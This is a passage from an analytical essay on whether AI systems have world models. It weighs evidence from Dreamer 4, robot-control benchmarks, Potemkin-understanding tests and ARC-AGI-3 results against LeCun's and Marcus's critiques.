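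People also tested Dreamer 4's simulator by playing in it. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft simulator. When players placed a few blocks in the earlier simulator, it tended to add large structures they had never built. Dreamer 4's simulator keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

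It needed few examples of actions. On a scale where 0% is the quality of its predictions when trained with no actions and 100% is the quality with actions for all 2,541 hours of video, it scored at least 85% on two measures of image quality with actions for only 100 hours. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it scored 76–80% in two other regions, which look completely different and which it had seen only in video without recorded actions. This supports LeCun's hope that a system can learn most of what it knows about a world by watching. However, the videos showed people building, digging and fighting, so they included the effects of many actions even where nobody had recorded the keystrokes.

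### Generating video and controlling a body

LeCun objects that generating video is different from modelling dynamics for control. A generator can succeed by producing one believable continuation, but a planner has to quickly predict what would follow from each of many actions, including foolish ones that seldom appear in videos.

Dreamer 4 is good evidence against the claim that models trained to reproduce pictures are useless for control, but weaker evidence against the rest of the objection. Its agent practises on predictions of compressed frames, which Hafner and colleagues turn into pictures only for people to look at. The main remaining difference from a JEPA is that the compressed frame must contain enough information to rebuild the picture. Dreamer 4 also acts directly when it plays, as in LeCun's Mode-1, without comparing possible futures, and people had written the sequence of subtasks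 that leads to a diamond. The agent has shown its skill only in a game. Hafner and colleagues also trained the simulator on robot recordings, and people could steer an imagined robot in it, but no real robot learned from it.

An agent can also plan without generating images. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman performance in several domains with a learned model that predicts only quantities relevant to planning.

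The comparisons so far do not settle which route is better. V-JEPA 2-AC chose robot actions much faster than a planner based on the video generator Cosmos, but the two networks differed in many other ways. Training LeWorldModel to reconstruct its images lowered its success on Push-T, but that scene is so plain that there is little to gain from recording details.

A fairer experiment would train two models of the same size on the same videos and actions, require only one to rebuild the picture, and use each to train or guide the same agent. Researchers could then add irrelevant detail, such as moving leaves or patterned floors. If LeCun is right, the model that rebuilds the picture should fall further behind as more of this detail is added. Researchers could also test scenes where the outcome depends on a small detail. In some of Kang and colleagues' videos, a difference of about one pixel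 determined whether a ball fitted through a gap, and the model that doesn't have to rebuild the picture might discard that difference.

Both models should also be tested on speeds and combinations that never occurred in training. If both failed in the same way as Kang and colleagues' networks, whether a model predicts pixels or representations would matter less than what data it is trained on.

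## General-purpose models on physical tasks

Dina reports that at a summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun granted that language models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams. He wants machines that understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. He argues that language models cannot do physical tasks, and that machines need far more practice to learn than a teenager or a cat. These claims need different evidence. Reliability is a further question, since a model can succeed often and still fail too unpredictably to be depended on.

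Results from the second half of 2026 mainly concern performance and reliability. These models were developed from text predictors, but they also learned from images, and some from recordings of robots, so their successes do not show what a system could learn from text alone.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 questions they wrote to be easy for people in *Humanity's First Exam*. Of these questions, 316 include a picture. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Other tasks include identifying what an arrow points to, sorting a list, and working out where an object ends up after several moves.

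The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong, so the exam overrepresents models' weaknesses. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions.

The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The main score for a group is the probability that four answers drawn at random for each variant, 16 in all, are all correct. If c of the six answers to a variant are right, that variant contributes a factor of

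C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. The factor is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. One slip in 24 answers therefore cuts the score for the whole group to a third.

| Model | One try | Every time | Maths and algorithms, every time | Vision, every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
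| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models average 86% on the stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability, since they solve practically every group at least once. But this standard is very lenient, since it requires only one right answer out of 16. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are evidence against this conclusion. Its score rises only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it gets four tries at a question and needs just one success. If its errors were random, its every-time score would be about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, but it is actually 92.4%. The best model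 therefore seems to get a few questions wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions they failed on all six tries and half from inconsistency.

The exam does not show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people answered the original question in each group with pen and paper. On the questions that stayed in the exam, they were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' score on one try. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat their answers. If a person were equally likely to make a mistake on each variant, and the mistakes were independent, they would get a whole group right on a single pass only about 70% of the time.

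Among all the questions the researchers considered, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on vision, while the models showed the opposite pattern.

### Errors of seeing

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). These shares are approximate because another language model assigned the causes. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

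Longer reasoning helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its every-time score in mathematics and algorithms fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Reasoning can catch calculation errors, but it probably cannot recover details that the network never extracted from the picture.

In 8% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a more familiar version of the question, such as the original form of a riddle in which one condition had been changed. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes a visual form of the same mistake, in which a model finds a misspelled word in a picture and reports the correct spelling. Critics of language models predict this kind of mistake, and it resembles the crude association that leads a model to say a steel tumbler will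 shatter, but it explains only a small part of the errors on the exam.

Other tests produce a different mix of errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture implies but does not show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The inference failures matter more for the dispute about world models, because a state includes facts that nobody can see directly.

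In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), models missed a larger share of the objects in more crowded scenes, and they lost track of a path within the first move or two, as if they had glanced at the picture instead of scanning it. Yet models do not share one large weakness. Of the 518 image questions in *HumanVQA* (2026) that at least 85% of people answered correctly, eleven strong models all solved 261, and only two were missed by nine or more of the models.

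In LeCun's architecture, most of these would be failures of the perception module, not the world model. A system that miscounts four mugs as five may still correctly predict what happens when one falls. Humanity's First Exam barely tests such predictions, since only 16 of its 544 questions concern everyday physics.

### Predicting the next state in words

A language model can also serve as a world model in the strong sense, at least for text environments. Given a description of the situation and an action, the model writes what happens next. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested trained models in five such environments. It examined whether their predictions were accurate and consistent, how much they improved with more data and larger networks, and whether they helped an agent act.

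Staying consistent over many steps is hard because errors can accumulate, as in any step-by-step prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues found that models with enough training captured the environments' dynamics coherently and improved predictably with more data and larger networks.

The predictions also helped, though the gains were modest. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, OpenAI's GPT-4o did 5.5% better when it could check an action against the world model first. In SciWorld, where agents carry out school science experiments in text, performance rose by 15% when agents were trained on world modelling before reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a stronger agent might gain less.

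These benefits depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered. The taxi networks trained only on efficient routes had a similar weakness.

Text environments also leave out most of the physical difficulty. "Put the plate in the rack" can be a single action in a text environment, but a robot has to find the plate, grasp it and lower it between the prongs.

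### Language models at the controls of a humanoid

In November 2026, language models attempted that task in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which the models controlled a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model receives a short statement of the goal and works as a coding agent, writing and running programs to look around and move the robot.

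Before the scored episodes, each model practises every task five times, in a new scene each time. Only the notes and code it writes carry over. It then attempts the task in ten unfamiliar scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each attempt with a copy of the same notes and code.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Like all the other models, it also walked to the goal in every navigation episode. These four tasks account for 40 of its successes. It succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes on the remaining tasks: delivering checkmate on a real board, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants, pouring water through a coffee dripper, loading a dishwasher and loading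 a washing machine.

Nearly all the models failed the last two tasks. Over 90 episodes in total, they put five dishes in the rack and no laundry in the machine.

The piano and abacus tasks require a model to work out an answer and then move a few rigid parts to fixed positions, whereas a shirt changes shape as soon as the robot touches it. This pattern fits LeCun's view that these models are better with symbols than with matter, but a failed episode alone does not show why the model failed. It may have misjudged the scene, mispredicted how the shirt would fold, or made a good plan but been unable to make the fingers carry it out.

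Performance also depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a *pretrained controller*, a separate network that has already learned the basic movements. Part of the credit then belongs to another component, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

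Results on real robots have improved quickly. In a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, a task at which earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts.

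Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in the company's ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes part of the delay to the time the models spend reasoning between commands, and warns that such control may be less reliable than established robotic systems.

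These results contradict the claim that language models are helpless in the physical world. The evidence is still consistent with the narrower claim that they are much worse with soft or awkward objects than with written problems.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 in a car factory

Developers can train a language model to output a robot's movements directly instead of asking it to write code for the robot. The result is a *vision-language-action model*. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's latest one on 10 November 2026.

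Google made the first Gemini Robotics by adding physical actions as a new kind of output to Gemini 2.0, which already handled text, images, sound and video (Google, *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*). Models of this type usually learn to act from recordings of robots, often ones that a person is operating by remote control. Each example pairs the camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the bracket", with the movement that followed. The network learns to predict that movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Its earlier training should let it recognise a bracket and interpret the instruction, so the recordings mainly need to teach it how to move.

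A second model does the planning. Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier pair in which the planning model gave the action model an instruction in ordinary language for each step. This resembles LeCun's hierarchy, except that the levels pass sentences to each other instead of learned representations. The action model maps images directly to movements, as in LeCun's Mode-1. Unlike V-JEPA 2's planner, it does not search through possible actions.

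In the factory trial, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate but notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

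Without those details, 96% is hard to interpret. If it came from 48 successes in 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%. Its meaning also depends on whether a success was a single bracket or a whole set of ten. If it was a single bracket, and errors are independent, the robot would complete a set only about two-thirds of the time, rather than 96% of the time.

The task is also narrow. The model's July predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, had very uneven results on a wider range of tasks. According to Google DeepMind's own figures, in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, it succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, which requires lining up the thread first. It picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7%. The newer model raised success rates on more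 than 200 real tasks by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the task. The factory result is good evidence that a model of this kind can do useful physical work, but it doesn't show that the same robot would be as dependable in a kitchen.

### Cats and learner drivers

LeCun argues that no robot matches a house cat and that no car learns to drive in a few hours of practice the way a teenager does. These comparisons are mostly about how quickly a system learns, which a success rate does not measure.

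The amount of practice varies widely across the robot results. Usually, a person guides the robot through a task hundreds of times before training begins, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training for the factory trial brought a marked improvement, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new machine in a few hours.

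General-purpose models sometimes need much less practice. In the humanoid test, they had five practice episodes per task. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth iteration, the model had produced a very good painting.

Whether this counts as fast learning depends on whether earlier experience is included. A teenager has spent some 17 years looking, moving and riding in cars before taking 20 hours of driving lessons, and a model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before its five practice episodes. Some models now learn some tasks in fewer practice attempts than many people would need, but children still need far less language in total than models do. A model that does well after five episodes may also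 have known most of what it needed beforehand.

LeCun's claim about learning speed therefore holds up better than his claim about performance. None of these tests involved driving a car. Comparing the robots with cats is even harder, because the tests included tasks cats can't do, such as adding on an abacus, and left out things cats do well, such as leaping onto a shelf. The laundry task comes closest to the kind of skill he has in mind, because it requires handling a soft object whose shape keeps changing. No model got a single sock into the drum, even after five rounds of practice.

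## Accounts of understanding and tests for it

Two people can accept every result described so far and still disagree about whether any of these models understands anything. A test can settle their disagreement only if they agree beforehand what each outcome would mean. In terms of probability,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | understands) / P(pass | does not understand).

Suppose a system correctly explains why a glass breaks on stone but not on a thick rug. If 95% of those who understand glasses could explain this, and only 5% of those who don't, the explanation multiplies the odds that the system understands glasses by 19. A critic may think that a language model without understanding would still produce the explanation 90% of the time, because it has read so many similar ones. For that critic, the explanation multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

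Searle's Chinese room is the extreme case, because its answers are perfect by assumption and the ratio is therefore 1 for any test of them. The same is largely true of the view that understanding a glass requires having handled one. Such views may be right, but better test scores can't count against them. Other accounts make claims that an experiment could contradict.

### Dominoes and prime numbers

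Gupta and Pruthi avoid defining understanding because they think any definition only shifts the problem to the words it uses. They argue from case studies instead.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that stand up again shortly after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips over the first. A "divisor stretch" falls if the machine finds a factor, and a "prime stretch" falls if it doesn't.

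A world model that tracks individual dominoes can represent that the divisor stretch is still standing because the neighbouring dominoes never fell, and it can trace this back indefinitely. Gupta and Pruthi argue that this misses the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

A person who knows this can predict the result for other inputs, while the simulator has to run the whole machine again each time. With one more domino in the input, the divisor stretch will fall, because 642 is even. With two more, it will stay up, because 643 is also prime.

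But the simulator also has an advantage. Suppose the machine tries every factor from 2 to 25, and someone removes a domino from the loop that tests for 2. The machine will report that 634 is prime, because the only other prime factor of 634 is 317, which is outside the range it tests. The simulator would predict this mistake, while a person who knew only that the machine detects primes would not. Understanding the machine requires both kinds of knowledge and an understanding of how they connect.

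One could therefore add "the number is prime" to the states that the world model represents. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and object that if any abstraction can count as a state, no counterexample could refute the theory.

That is a fair complaint about the theory in general, but a claim about a particular network can still be wrong. If researchers trained a network to predict the domino machine, they could probe it for a representation of primality and edit any they found. The claim that the network represents primality would fail if the probe could not separate primes from other numbers, or if the edit did not change which stretch the network expected to fall. Othello-GPT provides a precedent, because "mine" is not a physical property of a disc, yet editing that category changed the network's moves. The domino case shows that tracking physical objects is not enough, but it doesn't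 show that a world model can track only physical objects.

Gupta and Pruthi's second case concerns mathematical proofs. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to check every step of a proof and also to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". A proof checker such as Lean can check the steps but cannot explain why they come in that order. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad lists abilities that show this further understanding, such as identifying the key step, explaining why it was a natural one to try, and outlining the strategy. Researchers can test for all of these abilities.

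### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They ask what kind of mechanism inside a network could do this, and distinguish three grades of understanding.

*Conceptual* understanding requires a single internal feature that unites the many ways in which a thing can appear. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. The feature also affected the model's output. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

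*State-of-the-world* understanding requires links between features, and these links must correspond to facts, such as the link between Marie Curie and physics. The links can be fixed during training, or the network can update its representation as a situation changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of such updating is Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

*Principled* understanding requires a compact mechanism that replaces many separate facts. Suppose a network has to add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It could memorise all 144 sums, or it could learn something equivalent to turning the clock's hand through one angle and then another. In *grokking*, networks first memorise their training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begin to get new examples right. Their internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that a general rule has replaced the memorised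 answers.

By these criteria, someone who follows each domino has state-of-the-world understanding, and someone who knows about primes has principled understanding. The planetary-orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly, but when Vafa and colleagues tested it on forces, it showed no sign of principled understanding.

This account can be applied to a single task instead of a whole model, which suits networks that mix general rules with heuristics. However, its grades may not build on one another as neatly as proposed. For example, a tiny network that only does clock arithmetic could have a principled mechanism but hardly any concepts. The account also won't persuade anyone who rejects its starting point, such as someone who thinks connections between representations are worthless without contact with the things represented.

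Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that there may be several kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems. This would explain how a model can help prove a famous theorem and still fail to load a washing machine. But one could then excuse any failure by saying that the system has a different kind of understanding, so each proposed kind is useful only if it comes with a test that a system could fail.

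### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Gupta and Pruthi's third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they argue that understanding this theory requires knowing which problem it solved, which was why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Many students who can calculate those frequencies might fail this standard. A language model can recite the history from its training text, but that may be poor evidence that it understands what it is explaining.

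*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that an exam can cover only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Exams still work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions, which the paper calls a *keystone*, can therefore rule out all the usual human misunderstandings.

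In their notation, an interpretation f labels each possible use of a concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A model has *Potemkin understanding* if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, but f ≠ f*.

The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When it assessed the word afterward, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

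The main experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone was a definition of the concept, which the models got right 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, produce new examples and edit existing ones.

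In two further tests, a model had to judge its own work. In the first, it produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. In the second, it answered questions it had written and then graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of errors or disagreements. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled some of the published figures, and the table halves those to show plain percentages.

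| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Disagreed about own example | Disagreed about own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% | 41% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% | 31% |

Random guessing would give 50% for classifying and for both kinds of disagreement. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are often incoherent, not just slightly wrong. However, the two tests of self-agreement rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were by far the worst at recognising their own examples, but the best and third best of nine models at agreeing with their own answers. If both tests measured the coherence of a model's concepts, their rankings would probably be more similar.

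One objection is that correctly defining a concept is not enough evidence that even a person understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications before counting a concept as understood, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. But they then required ten more correct answers, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

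More seriously, they did not measure how people perform on these tasks. They use examples to support their claim that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but people also define concepts correctly and then misapply them. Physics teachers use the Force Concept Inventory because students who can state Newton's laws often apply them wrongly to everyday situations.

The method also counts every error as a misunderstanding, including slips. For example, Claude correctly said that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then disagreed with its own answer. Many people who know what a cousin is would also be confused by this question.

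The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about models from late 2026. The warning about exams still applies. If a model can define a concept correctly but misjudge a quarter of the examples, a correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding than it would be from a student.

### Games without instructions

Testing a system on something nobody has written about makes recitation less useful. In 2025 Lance Ying and colleagues proposed evaluating world models with unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, has built the best-known test of this kind.

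*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Later levels combine rules that the player discovered in earlier ones. The designers avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, simple physics and agents with goals.

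The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the system takes a, it receives

(h/a)²,

with a small bonus for beating people. Taking twice as many actions as people therefore earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first, at human speed, scores 1/15, or 6.7%.

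Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A few weeks later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores changed quickly after that, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The table also includes ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which a system infers a rule from a few pairs of grids without taking any actions.

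| Date listed (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Part of the rise comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the official harness.

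ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a similar comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also needed to keep its hidden reasoning to score 100%. Letting a model remember its own reasoning seems fair, since people remember theirs, but ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage with its notes alone.

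With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

These scores are strong evidence that the best models can discover how an unfamiliar system responds to their actions and use this to reach goals. But the games are far simpler than a kitchen, because their rules never change, nothing happens between turns, and the player sees the grid exactly. Developers may also have trained models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect this by reporting that, in the earlier tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the standard numbering of the ARC colours although the prompt had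 not mentioned it. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so memorised solutions are useless, but practice at this type of game could still help.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models learn the games. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud in 144 successful attempts and examined written records from successful language-model agents. People and models used analogies at similar rates, in 26% and 22% of attempts. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one model compared a game to peg solitaire. Both groups also corrected about three quarters of their mistaken beliefs about the rules.

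Rough descriptions of a rule appeared in 50% of human attempts and 14% of the models'. For example, a person might say that an enemy follows the player's path without mentioning its delay. A model's description might include the exact rows that a guard visits and the length of its round trip. Some of this difference may come from the method, because people talking while they play have little time to be precise.

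### Marcus's missing record

Marcus's definition of a world model is stricter than the 2025 formal definition used for Othello-GPT, because it requires a persistent internal record that the system can update. His example of ChatGPT breaking a chess rule it had stated correctly also clearly fits the Potemkin pattern.

GPT-6 Astra keeps a record of this kind in its notes. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it is facing. When ARC Prize let the model run code, it wrote programs that read the board, simulated moving guards, planned routes and compared its predictions with what happened. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used the same idea with a smaller open model that had no internet access. Its agents stored confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and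 reusable programs in files, and reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

Marcus could correctly reply that these records are outside the network. But a language model's weights do not change during a game, so the surrounding software has to supply anything the model remembers from one turn to the next, as text or stored computations. No such model could keep an updatable record that is "internal" to its weights, but the best current systems do keep one in these games if "internal" means inside the whole system. The games are not chess, and success in them does not prove that GPT-6 Astra never makes an illegal move. Many other current models still do badly. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%, although it does not state which harness each model used.

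### What a pass or a failure shows

The tests in this debate fall into four kinds, which support different conclusions.

| Kind of test | Examples | What a pass shows | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Probes and edits in Othello-GPT | The network encodes a fact and, if edits work, uses it for this task | The fact is missing, or the researchers looked for the wrong categories |
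| Behavioural | Potemkin questions; compression and distinction | The answers fit one consistent account over the range tested | The system lacks a distinction, lost track, or made a slip |
| Transfer | The inductive bias probe; predicting forces from orbits | What the system learned earlier helps with a new task | The knowledge is missing, or the new training did not use it or damaged it |
| Control | ARC-AGI-3; robot tasks | The whole system knows enough about the effects of its actions to reach these goals | Perception, memory, search or movement failed, or the world model did |

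In a control test, every component has to work at once, so a pass is hard to dismiss. A failure is harder to interpret because it could have many causes. For example, a change of settings tripled GPT-5.6's score. Behavioural failures are most informative when they form a pattern. The taxi network's failures after almost every detour can't be dismissed as chance errors, as a single wrong turn could be.

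Combining these kinds of test would remove some of the ambiguities. GPT-6 Astra writes down part of its world model, so researchers could change one line of its notes mid-game, such as the position of a guard, and see whether its next action reflects the change. This would be equivalent to turning over a disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. Researchers could also secretly change a rule of the game and count how many actions the model wastes before it revises its notes. People would have to play the altered games too, since nobody knows how quickly they would notice the change.
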